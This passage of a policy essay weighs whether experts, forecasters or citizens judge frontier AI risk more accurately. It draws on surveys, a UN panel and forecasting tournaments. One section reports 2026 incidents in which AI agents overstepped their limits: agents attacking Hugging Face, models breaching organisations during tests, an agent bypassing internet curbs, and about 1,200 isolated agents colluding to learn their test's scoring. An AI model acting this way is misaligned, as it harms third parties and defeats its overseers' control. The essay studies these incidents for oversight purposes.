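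For 18 of 24 types of risk, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 at 10 percent or more if companies and governments carried on as they were. A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses. They put the chance at 21.5 percent for dangerous AI capabilities and 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts. They also note that experts rated the severity of risks only in their own areas, where their concern may be greatest.

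One result in the study points the other way. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when every expert could pick three top concerns from the whole list, but 20th when only people with relevant expertise rated severity. So specialists are not always more alarmed about their own subject than their colleagues, although the two questions measured somewhat different things. Price's principle, like the arithmetic in the release example, is that a worse possible outcome justifies acting on a smaller risk. That is a reason to act cautiously on the experts' figures, but it does not make the figures more likely to be right.

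The survey included only nine participants from frontier companies, so it also provides little evidence about how developers' own staff judge these risks. In the earlier example, the safety researchers' average was too high and the company's was too low, so an average of the two groups would have been much closer to 6 percent. Adding more company staff to the survey might help similarly, but they would also have financial stakes.

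No one took part as an affected person, either. The experts rated AI users and members of the public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but as having only minimal or moderate responsibility for dealing with them. Saeri and colleagues point out that the actors with the most responsibility are therefore not the most exposed, which gives them weak incentives to act. The experts agreed closely on who was most vulnerable, but they were mostly judging other people's exposure, and those people had no chance to correct them.

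### The United Nations panel

The United Nations has tried to assemble a broader group. It says its General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and in February 2026 appointed 40 members recommended by the Secretary-General. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists eight nationals of African countries. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's best-known computer scientists, and Maria Ressa, a journalist. The panel includes employees of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce, but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

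The panel is much more varied by nationality than by profession. Most members are computer scientists or AI researchers, and at least four of the eight African members hold posts at universities in Europe or North America. None of the 40 short biographies mentions biological weapons or biosecurity. Researchers from different continents who trained in the same discipline may well know different things about how people use AI, but they could still all miss the same fact about a pathogen.

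The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that the companies under evaluation largely design the evaluation methods, and that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. It also finds that research on the effects of AI concentrates on rich, English-speaking settings. One result is that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data. The report gives the example of an East African scam that uses mobile money and a local language, which safeguards designed around English might not catch.

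The other main international assessment is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also led. The two differ mainly in coverage, with the UN panel also considering the benefits of AI, children's rights, farming and poorer countries' inability to test the models they use. They reach similar conclusions on dangerous capabilities and loss of control, and both describe policymakers as facing an "evidence dilemma", in which proof of a danger may arrive too late to act on. Because they share a leader and much of their evidence, their agreement is not independent confirmation. The UN panel's first comprehensive report, which the United Nations (2026) expects in 2027, may differ more.

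Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden question the panel's independence in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They object that the panel has published no declarations of its members' interests and presents a smooth consensus where 40 experts must have disagreed. They add that it relies on developers' evidence about capabilities while criticising developers for assessing themselves. They also think its emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrors the research of some of its most prominent members. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel and left its procedures vague. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, a plenary of member states decides the rules on conflicts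 of interest.

Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of capture, and the match between the panel's priorities and its members' research is ambiguous. Members may have emphasised catastrophic risk because they study it, or they may study it because the evidence convinced them that it matters most. Declarations of interest would help readers discount financial motives but would not reveal a shared intellectual commitment.

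### Who noticed what went wrong in 2026

In several incidents that came to light between July and September 2026, an AI system went beyond what its developer or testers had authorised. These incidents allow a rough test of whether outsiders notice what insiders miss.

| Incident | Who noticed | When | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | Hugging Face, the victim | Attack on 11–13 July, disclosed on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July | Its own computers |
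| Anthropic's models breached three organisations during tests | Anthropic | Breaches from April onwards, disclosed on 30 July | Its own models and tests |
| An OpenAI agent got past limits on its internet access during training | OpenAI | 20 September | Its own training run |
| A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated targets outside its task | Britain's AI Security Institute | Reported on 28 September | The unreleased model, with some safeguards off |
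| GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised limits | OpenAI | Before a release planned for October | Its own unreleased model |

The Hugging Face case fits the argument best. OpenAI was running the agents, yet it attributed the attack to them only a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Hugging Face could see that somebody had broken into its systems without knowing anything about OpenAI's models, but it could not tell from its own computers what the agents had been trying to do. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage.

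In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) also found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test would score them, not to steal its answers, so better protection of the answers alone would not have removed the motive. METR could hardly have learned this without records of the agents' activity, which Hugging Face did not have.

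Developers caught the other failures in the table themselves, except for the one the British institute found. In *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anadolu Agency attributed the second case to misconfigured evaluations. Two rival companies had therefore trusted test environments that did not contain their agents, which suggests an industry-wide blind spot. Anthropic disclosed the breaches ten days after OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. The earlier case may have prompted Anthropic to look, though the timing doesn't prove it.

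OpenAI acted on its own findings despite its financial stakes. It stopped the training run in which the agent had got past its limits (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026) and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). However, the table includes only failures that became public. It would omit any problem that a company kept quiet about or that nobody noticed, so nobody can calculate from it how often developers catch their own errors.

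The Next Web reported in September that, in the British institute's tests, the early version of GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier OpenAI model. The institute had switched off OpenAI's protective filters, so the figures reflect what the model tended to do, not how often the released version would do it. The testers were outsiders, but they were specialists with access that the public did not have.

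### Checking is different from voting

Randomly chosen citizens noticed none of these failures. The outsiders who noticed them were an affected company and a specialised government institute, and the outsiders who helped explain the first failure were also specialists. This does not show that citizens judge AI risk badly, because nobody had put them in a position to notice the failures. These cases also leave out the everyday harms that affected people often notice first.

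The incidents show why an outsider can be valuable without being as competent as the insiders. Suppose a developer's monitoring misses 20 of every 100 breaches. A second team in the same company, with the same training and records, might miss the same 20. An outside organisation that misses half of all breaches, for unrelated reasons, would catch about ten of those 20. One justified alarm is enough to reveal a breach, so adding a less accurate checker can help even where adding a less accurate voter would not.

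Adding checkers helps only if somebody can tell justified alarms from false ones, because each new checker will also raise some false alarms. Hugging Face could examine its own systems and document the intrusion, but a citizen worried by a news report about an unreleased model has no comparable evidence. The argument therefore adds to the case for an incident-reporting system whose reports developers must investigate, and for outside specialists who collect their own evidence about hidden capabilities.

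Randomly chosen citizens have one clear advantage over both groups because they seldom own shares in an AI company or need a job in the field. A mini-public of such citizens, with no past approvals to defend, could ask a developer why it had accepted a warning sign that its own earlier policy treated as serious. But someone other than the developer would need to tell them that the policy had changed.

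Outside specialists may also lose some independence. METR and the British institute depend on developers for access to unreleased models, which gives them a reason to avoid offending those developers. An evaluator embedded with a company's staff for years could also come to accept the same anomalies as the staff, much as NASA's engineers came to accept damaged seals. Replacing evaluators every few years would reduce that risk, but each new team would know the company's systems less well than the one it replaced.

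## The objection that judging AI risk takes specialised and secret knowledge

Apart from Hugging Face, the outsiders who caught or explained the failures of 2026 were specialists with access to records or models that the public could not see. The expertise objection holds that this is normal, because judging frontier AI risk takes training that most people lack and evidence that developers do not publish. A university virologist has some of the training but little of the evidence, and a randomly chosen citizen who could read all of a developer's files could not interpret most of them.

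### Guardians, juries and regulators

The American political scientist Robert Dahl examined the argument from specialised knowledge in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). The argument supports a position he called guardianship, after the rulers in Plato's *Republic*. It starts from a principle that democrats also accept, that people should not govern if they aren't competent to. Every democracy applies this principle to children. Defenders of guardianship add that most adults aren't competent either when the subject is hard enough, and that a society could select or train a minority who are.

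Dahl divides competence to govern into understanding which ends are right, being disposed to pursue them, and knowing the technical means. Nuclear weapons seemed to be the strongest case for rule by guardians because the subject was technical, governments kept much of it secret, a mistake could kill millions, and a president might have only minutes to decide. Dahl thought Americans had in practice already handed these decisions to a small group.

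He still rejected the argument. Weapons scientists and strategists have technical knowledge, but deciding how many deaths to risk to deter an enemy is partly a moral judgment, and their training gives them no advantage in making it. Each specialist also masters only part of the technical side.

Frontier AI is also technical, partly secret and possibly catastrophic. Developers usually have weeks instead of minutes to make decisions, but Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, lists speed among the reasons for expert leadership, because AI changes faster than democratic institutions can deliberate. Ter-Minassian also presents the French philosopher of science Étienne Klein's argument that scientific truth comes from testing and not from agreement. Klein is right, but a citizens' vote would only estimate whether a model is safe, so the objection also depends on that estimate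 being a poor one.

Jason Brennan makes the best-known recent case for rule by the knowledgeable in *Against Democracy* (2016). One vote almost never decides an election, he argues, so voters have little reason to learn about politics or to question what they already believe, and most do neither. He compares an electorate to a jury. A defendant should not have to accept the verdict of jurors who ignore the evidence, fail to understand it or take bribes, and Brennan thinks people should not have to accept an incompetent electorate's decisions either. The remedies he considers include extra votes for people who pass a test and a council of experts that can veto laws. Another is a statistical method that asks people what they want and what they know, then estimates what they would want if they knew more.

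Brennan explains voters' ignorance by pointing out that one voter among millions gains almost nothing by studying. This explanation does not apply well to a mini-public, because a member of a panel of 100 can affect its recommendation and the organisers give her time and briefings. A few weekends may still be too little time to learn the subject. Brennan's comparison of voters to jurors also counts against developers, since a juror who profits from an acquittal is as unfit as an inattentive one. Estlund's reply to rule by the knowledgeable is that knowing better does not give anyone the right to be in charge. That reply concerns authority and does not dispute the claim that the knowledgeable judge more accurately.

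Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI, but mostly for reasons other than their lack of expertise. He argues that wider participation answers no real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, uses resources in ways that lead to injustice, and is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it. Only his remaining objection, that the proposal is morally myopic and would create oversights of its own, comes close to a claim about the accuracy of judgments. His alternative is to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, so he is not defending rule by the knowledgeable.

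Himmelreich's point about duplication is his most useful one for accuracy. Legislators and regulators already bring some outside judgment to AI, so an organiser should compare what a citizens' assembly would catch with what those officials would catch anyway. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight sceptical arguments that they consider plausible but mistaken. They also observe that people still disagree about what democratizing AI means. Someone who wants elected control of a regulator, for example, may not disagree with Himmelreich.

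### What outsiders cannot see

Some advocates of participation accept that knowledge of frontier AI is concentrated. DemNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* states that a handful of private firms hold most of the expertise, and treats this as a reason to give the public more power. Training more outsiders would not be enough, because developers also withhold four kinds of evidence. They have safety reasons for this, and usually commercial ones too.

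| What outsiders cannot see | Safety reason | Commercial reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Giving many people access could cause the harm that testers are looking for | Rivals could learn what is coming or copy it |
| Internal test results | Attackers could learn which tasks the model does well | Bad results may cost sales, and good ones may help rivals |
| Security weaknesses | Thieves and attackers could use them before the developer fixes them | Customers may lose confidence |
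| Hazardous biological detail | Test questions and good answers could serve as instructions | Little or none |

Developers often give commercial and safety reasons for secrecy together. In its technical report on GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI left out the model's size and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications", without specifying which details it withheld for which reason. An outsider can address a commercial concern by signing a confidentiality agreement, but a safety concern is harder to address because it applies to anyone who might leak or misuse the information.

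Two developers' reports from 2025 withheld information mainly for safety reasons. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May, described a small trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63 percent. The company published these figures but not the plans. In July, OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, reported, without giving the methods, that the British institute had found general ways around the agent's biological safeguards. There is less reason to withhold such a method once the developer has blocked it, but a working recipe for a pathogen stays dangerous.

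Other restrictions have little to do with safety. Anthropic's limits on what METR's embedded evaluators can see presumably protect privacy and the company's legal and competitive position. Some results are merely published late, as when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its first model card about three weeks later. The public learned from a newspaper that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

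### Analysts with secrets and forecasters without them

The usual evidence that secret information matters less than its holders think comes from American intelligence. *More Chatter Than Needed*, a November 2013 Washington Post column by David Ignatius, reported that the top forecasters in a government-funded tournament did about 30 percent better than the average intelligence analyst, although the analysts could read intercepted messages. Karvetski (2021), in *Superforecasters*, a paper for the company that grew out of the winning team, put the superforecasters' advantage at over 30 percent. If amateurs using public information can forecast better than analysts with access to secrets, then perhaps outsiders can judge AI risk without seeing a developer's files.

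*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) describes the two projects in the comparison. One was a prediction market on a classified computer network, where intelligence staff traded shares in possible events. If a share that paid one point when an event happened traded at 0.6, the market's estimate of the event's probability was 60 percent. Between 2010 and 2020, about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts there. The other was a tournament for outside research teams. The Good Judgment Project won it, using volunteers who mostly stated probabilities directly and then combining their estimates.

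Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament for the government, compared the classified market with the project's best method on 139 questions from the autumn of 2013 to the early summer of 2014. The score was the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so lower was better. The market scored 0.23 and the project's method scored 0.15, which was 34.7 percent better when calculated from the unrounded scores.

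That figure does not compare superforecasters with analysts, as Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin pointed out for the research consultancy Arb in a forum post, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022). The winning method, All Surveys Logit, combined forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters. It gave more weight to people with good records, then pushed the combined forecast towards 0 or 100 percent. Goldstein's team chose it after seeing the scores of about twenty methods, although several others came within 2 percent of it. The analysts made their forecasts through a thinly traded market, which Leech and Yagudin think generally does worse than a well-weighted pool.

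Leech and Yagudin also misdescribed the study at first, and changed "superforecasters" to the project's "best-performing aggregation method" after readers objected. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives at Good Judgment, confirmed that the winning pool was mixed. They added that superforecasters got their own market the following year and that it was about as accurate as All Surveys Logit, but nobody ran it on the same questions as the classified market. They also did not know what Ignatius had seen, since fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when his column appeared.

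A fairer comparison is between the classified market and the project's own prediction market, whose volunteers had no secret information. Leech and Yagudin report that the two did about equally well. According to a statement quoted in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project beat the classified market by 25 or 30 percent, about the same margin by which superforecasters beat the project's own market. If so, the two markets were about level, and most of the project's lead came from better forecasters and better ways of combining their answers.

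Secret information therefore gave the analysts no visible advantage, but this does not show that it was worthless. The volunteers may have tried harder because they received gift cards. Analysts who specialised in one region may have traded on questions about another. A reader of the Arb review suggested that people may give secret information too much weight because it is secret. Any of these could have cancelled out a real benefit. The simple average of the project's forecasters did notably worse than the analysts' market, so outsiders did not beat insiders without careful selection and weighting.

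A smaller study comes closer to measuring what intelligence reports add. Five analysts gave their own forecasts on questions taken from reports that other people had written, then read the reports and forecast again. Mandel (2019) reanalysed the data in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is...* and found that the analysts' average score improved by about 23 percent, from 0.194 to 0.150. The classified market scored 0.188 on the same questions. The analysts also had newer information when they forecast again, which would exaggerate the value of the reports, but they may already have known some of the secrets, which would understate it.

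### When the secret is the decisive measurement

Outsiders can forecast many political events well because much of the evidence is public. Samotin and colleagues illustrate prediction markets with the question of whether North Korea will test a nuclear weapon by a given date. Anyone can look up how often it has tested before and what its government has announced, and an intercepted message adds to that long public record. For an unreleased AI model, the only such record is what earlier models could do.

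Suppose, as in the earlier voting example, that one in twenty new models is dangerous, and that a developer's laboratory trial raises an alarm for 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of harmless ones. For 1,000 models, the results would be as follows.

| Trial result | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| No alarm | 5 | 855 | 0.6% |

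Someone who doesn't know the result can do no better than estimate a 5 percent risk for every model. If releasing a dangerous model is 99 times worse than needlessly withholding a harmless one, it is better to withhold any model with more than a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. She would therefore withhold all 1,000 models and cause 950 needless delays. Someone who knows the result would release the 860 models without an alarm. Five of these would be dangerous, which is as bad as 495 needless delays. Adding the 95 false alarms brings the total to the equivalent of 590 needless delays. Forecasting skill can't close this gap, because the outsider's 5 percent estimate is already perfectly calibrated.

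Learning the result reduces the average squared error of the forecasts by only about a quarter, roughly as much as Mandel's analysts improved. That looks modest in a forecasting tournament, but here it reverses the decision for 860 of 1,000 models. So even if secret intelligence improves forecasts only a little on average, a developer's secret test result could still matter a great deal.

A trial this good would also make a developer's conflict of interest harmless. The company in the earlier example bears a tenth of the harm, so its limit is about 9 percent. It would still make the same choices as a careful regulator, because 0.6 percent is below both limits and 32 percent is above both.

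The objection is much weaker if the trial is poor. Suppose it raises an alarm for 60 percent of dangerous models and 30 percent of harmless ones. The chance of danger is then 9.5 percent after an alarm and 2.9 percent without one. Both figures are above 1 percent, so no result could justify release. Outside specialists who knew how the trial worked could point this out without seeing the result. The company, with its limit of 9 percent, would release the model whenever there was no alarm.

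### Experts outside their own field

Dahl's point that no specialist masters the whole subject applies to the release example, because deciding whether to release the model takes knowledge of laboratory work, machine learning, terrorist groups and hospitals. A virologist is a layperson when she reads an engineer's report on whether the model hid its abilities during testing, and so is the engineer when the subject is viruses.

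Christensen, Holst and Molander (2022), in *Expertise, policy-making and democracy*, find the same problem in the coronavirus pandemic. Epidemiologists knew more than most people about how a virus spreads, but not about how restrictions affect the economy or children, or how to weigh those effects against deaths. When crowds gathered to demonstrate, epidemiologists saw a danger of infection, legal experts saw a right, and some political scientists saw democratic participation. Sweden's experts recommended much softer measures than those in Denmark, Finland and Norway. Ter-Minassian cites lockdowns as a case where expertise had to override public opinion, but according to Christensen and colleagues, politicians in Norway and Denmark chose stricter lockdowns than their epidemiologists advised.

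This is a good reply to anyone who would leave the decision to one profession, but it doesn't show that randomly chosen citizens would do better. A specialist is a layperson in every field but her own, while they are laypeople in all of them. Christensen and colleagues accept that most people cannot assess a virologist's reasoning directly. They have to rely on signs such as her position and publications, which don't help when two well-qualified experts disagree. These signs are even less useful in frontier AI, because much of the important work is unpublished. The reply therefore supports a panel of specialists from several fields, each explaining her part to the others, who would often need the same plain explanations as citizens.

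### Secrecy and uncorrected mistakes

Rival researchers can find the flaws in a published experiment, but not in a test that a developer keeps to itself. Intelligence agencies have the same difficulty. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, wrote that the American agencies did not systematically check how accurate their estimates were, so there was no way to tell whether their famous failures were typical. Without such checks, analysts have little chance to learn from their mistakes.

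The agencies made little use of the classified market even when they had evidence that it was a better method. Later research found it more accurate than traditional intelligence reports, though Mandel disputes this. One official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports had ever cited the market. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about why it was used so little. Sixty percent pointed to bureaucratic politics, for instance analysts who had built careers on knowing a subject and had no incentive to use the crowd's forecasts. Fifty-six percent said that decision-makers had little interest in numerical probabilities, and 48 percent said that people did not know how accurate the forecasts were. The interviewees had all come across the projects, and many may have been sympathetic to them.

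AI developers differ in one respect, because customers, competitors and independent researchers test their models after release, and some mistaken judgments come to light. But these checks don't cover models that the company uses only internally, or dangers that first appear in a catastrophe. The reply shows that insiders' judgments are less reliable than their access suggests, but this doesn't make outsiders more reliable, because they can't correct insiders' mistakes without seeing the evidence. Publishing everything would be unsafe because some of the details are dangerous.

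### How much evidence is enough

In 1953 the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgments as part of their work. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

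For example, suppose a laboratory trial has ten novices try a stand-in task with a new model. Each novice has a 10 percent chance of completing it if the model is harmless and a 30 percent chance if it is dangerous. If the testers raise an alarm when at least two novices succeed, they catch 85 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 26 percent of harmless ones. If they require at least three successes, they catch 62 percent and wrongly flag 7 percent.

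If one model in twenty is dangerous, and missing one is 30 times as bad as a false alarm, the lower bar is better. Over 1,000 models, its mistakes are as bad as 475 false alarms, compared with 641 for the higher bar. If missing a dangerous model is only ten times as bad, the higher bar is better, with mistakes as bad as 258 false alarms, compared with 325 for the lower bar. A tester who writes "two or more" into the protocol is therefore weighing an outbreak against a needless delay, which she can't do from her knowledge of viruses alone, though she may think of the number as a technical detail.

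Richard Jeffrey, another American philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report the evidence and a probability, and let others decide what to do. In the example, the testers would report that three of the ten novices had succeeded. That would be better practice, and developers could often follow it. But Rudner had argued that settling on a probability also means accepting that it is correct.

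Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), showed that value judgments enter earlier as well. One of her cases is a study of rats fed dioxin. Pathologists who examined the same liver slides years apart counted different numbers of tumours. When a slide is borderline, a pathologist more worried about missing a cause of cancer has reason to count a tumour, while one more worried about needless regulation has reason not to. Similarly, before the testers can report "three of ten", they must decide whether a novice who got all but the last step right has succeeded.

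In 2025, two AI developers reported taking precautions without proof that their models were dangerous. Anthropic put stricter protections around Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a dangerous level of capability. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Each company could have waited for proof instead. Laboratory results show how uncertain the danger is, but not whether uncertainty should count for or against release.

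This reply weakens the objection more than the previous two, because it identifies a part of the decision where specialised knowledge gives no advantage. But it doesn't show that adding citizens would make the decision more accurate, since nobody can score choices about acceptable risk for accuracy. It works better as an argument about whose values should count.

### Aims from citizens, means from experts

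The political philosopher Thomas Christiano has proposed that citizens choose society's basic aims and the trade-offs between them, while experts and officials work out how to achieve those aims. On the release decision, citizens might say that they would accept 99 needless delays to prevent one attack, which they could do without knowing any virology or seeing any secrets. Specialists would then estimate whether the probability of harm was below 1 percent.

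The division is less clean in practice. Douglas's argument implies that experts' own values affect their estimates. Citizens who have set a limit of 1 percent won't know that the testers counted nearly successful novices as failures, so specialists would have to list such choices and the reasons for them. An aim may also depend on facts that only experts know. People might accept a delay of two months to avoid a small risk but not a delay of two years, so they can't decide until they know how long a safer version would take.

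In the French Citizens' Convention on Climate, which began in 2019, the government set the aim and citizens worked out the means. The aim was to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030 in a socially just way, and 150 randomly selected citizens produced 149 proposals over seven sessions. Ter-Minassian takes this as evidence that citizens can handle complex subjects. But participants sometimes felt that the experts assisting them were steering the discussion, particularly when the advice conflicted with the citizens' priorities. The number of proposals is also weak evidence of how many would have worked.

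Christiano recognises that citizens need some way of knowing whether experts are pursuing the aims they chose. Part of his answer is that people in different roles can understand much of what the others say. An economist can follow much of what an epidemiologist says, a well-informed official can follow the economist, and a journalist can follow the official, so there is a good chance that someone will notice a serious distortion and object. This check fails at the first step if nobody outside the company can see the evidence. Dividing the labour therefore answers the objection about specialised knowledge better than the objection about secret knowledge.

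### How far the objection reaches in the release example

The objection is strongest for judgment (a), what the model can do, because the developer has the model and the test results, and interpreting them takes training. But as long as outsiders can't see that evidence, the objection applies to forecasters and outside virologists almost as much as to citizens, and adding any number of them would not make their collective judgment more accurate than their shared evidence allows. Secrecy matters less after release, because independent specialists can test the model themselves.

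For judgment (b), the likelihood of serious harm, the developer also lacks some of the relevant information. Suppose the likelihood is the product of three chances: that the model gives real help, that a capable group tries to use it, and that the group succeeds. A withheld test result might raise the first chance from 30 to 90 percent, which would triple the product. But two reasonable assessors could put the second chance at 1 percent and 10 percent, and nothing in the developer's files would settle that tenfold difference. Intelligence agencies know about some of the groups, companies that make DNA know about suspicious orders, and skilled forecasters may be good at estimating how often such groups act. The evidence from the forecasting tournament is most relevant here, provided the forecasters know the test result or can give one estimate for each possible result.

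Judgment (c), who would be harmed and how badly, depends much less on secret information. Epidemiologists can model an outbreak of a known disease from published research, and hospital staff know how many isolation beds they have. The developer may need to withhold which pathogen the model helped with, but a panel could work from a few publicly described diseases that spread at similar rates. Modelling an outbreak takes specialists, but they don't have to be AI specialists, and the objection is no reason to exclude hospital staff or residents who know how the harm would reach them.

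In judgment (d), how much risk is acceptable, specialised knowledge matters mainly for understanding what the evidence can show. Someone who wants a filter to let through fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests should know that 300 tests without a failure are not enough. At the usual 95 percent level of confidence, they show only that the filter lets through fewer than about 1 in 100, and showing fewer than 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such tests. A statistician can explain this in a few minutes without revealing anything secret, but her expertise does not determine how many needless delays the panel should accept to prevent one outbreak.

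## How experts, skilled forecasters and the public have judged AI so far

If the expertise objection is right, specialists should forecast AI better than skilled forecasters without specialist training, and both groups should do better than the public. Most of the evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist, Philip Tetlock, pioneered the study of superforecasters. Since 2022 the institute has asked all three groups about AI and compared their answers with what happened. So far, this comparison has been possible mostly for questions about what AI can do, and hardly at all for questions about how much harm it will cause.

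### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They worked through 172 questions in teams, read one another's reasoning, and could earn money for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By the middle of 2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the two groups' forecasts on those questions.

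Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores spread), which could easily be chance. A separate sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That is the distance between the middle of a ranking and 3 percent from the bottom.

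Part of that gap may come from a difference in effort, since the participants had months to work on their forecasts while the public sample answered a survey. The result is therefore evidence about people who answer without briefing or discussion, and a mini-public might do better.

The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, much as expected from the averaging identity. If taking the median had helped the public as much, the public's median would still have been 0.8 standard deviations behind a typical participant and 1.8 behind the participants' median.

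Individually, the participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. There is weak evidence that the participants' median forecast beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

### Surprised in the same direction

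Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave in 2022 to four results that AI systems had achieved by July 2025.

| What AI systems achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
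| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better here, giving each of the four results a probability two to four times higher than the superforecasters did. Together the results are little more evidence than one would be, because the rapid improvement of large language models drove all four. If they were unrelated, they would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'.

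On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, but the superforecasters came closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts on both climate technology and AI, which made them more accurate on the first and less accurate on the second, a difference that the near-tie in overall accuracy does not show.

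Averaging the two groups' forecasts would not have corrected the errors about AI, because any weighted average of 8.6 and 2.3 percent is still far too low for an event that happened.

Experts again underestimated AI progress. Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. Late that year it asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert forecast a best score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The miss was smaller than it looks because, as one reader noted, the test had only 15 problems.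 Earlier models had together solved three of them, and GPT-5.2 solved five.

The public tends to expect even slower progress than experts do. In the panel's first three surveys, the public's median forecast implied slower progress in 71 percent of comparisons and faster progress in 21 percent. For example, 23 percent of experts but only 6 percent of the public predicted that AI would master FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2030. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that Epoch AI, which runs the test, had declared its hardest tier saturated in September 2026.

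### What adding the public does to a capability forecast

The clearest recent comparison comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May 2026, a panel of superforecasters, experts and members of the public forecast when an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time, on METR's measure, at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

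Nobody can score those answers yet, but there are signs that all three are too late. When the survey opened, the best model could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 80 percent success. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3 hours among the public, 3.4 among the experts and 3.5 among the superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already above the public's forecast for the end of the year.

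Going from there to eight hours takes about 1.4 doublings. The British AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), estimated that this measure doubles every 4.2 months, which would mean eight hours by about the end of 2026. Confirming that a model has reached eight hours may be difficult, because a model that good would probably complete tasks much longer than 16 hours half the time, and METR already calls its measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours.

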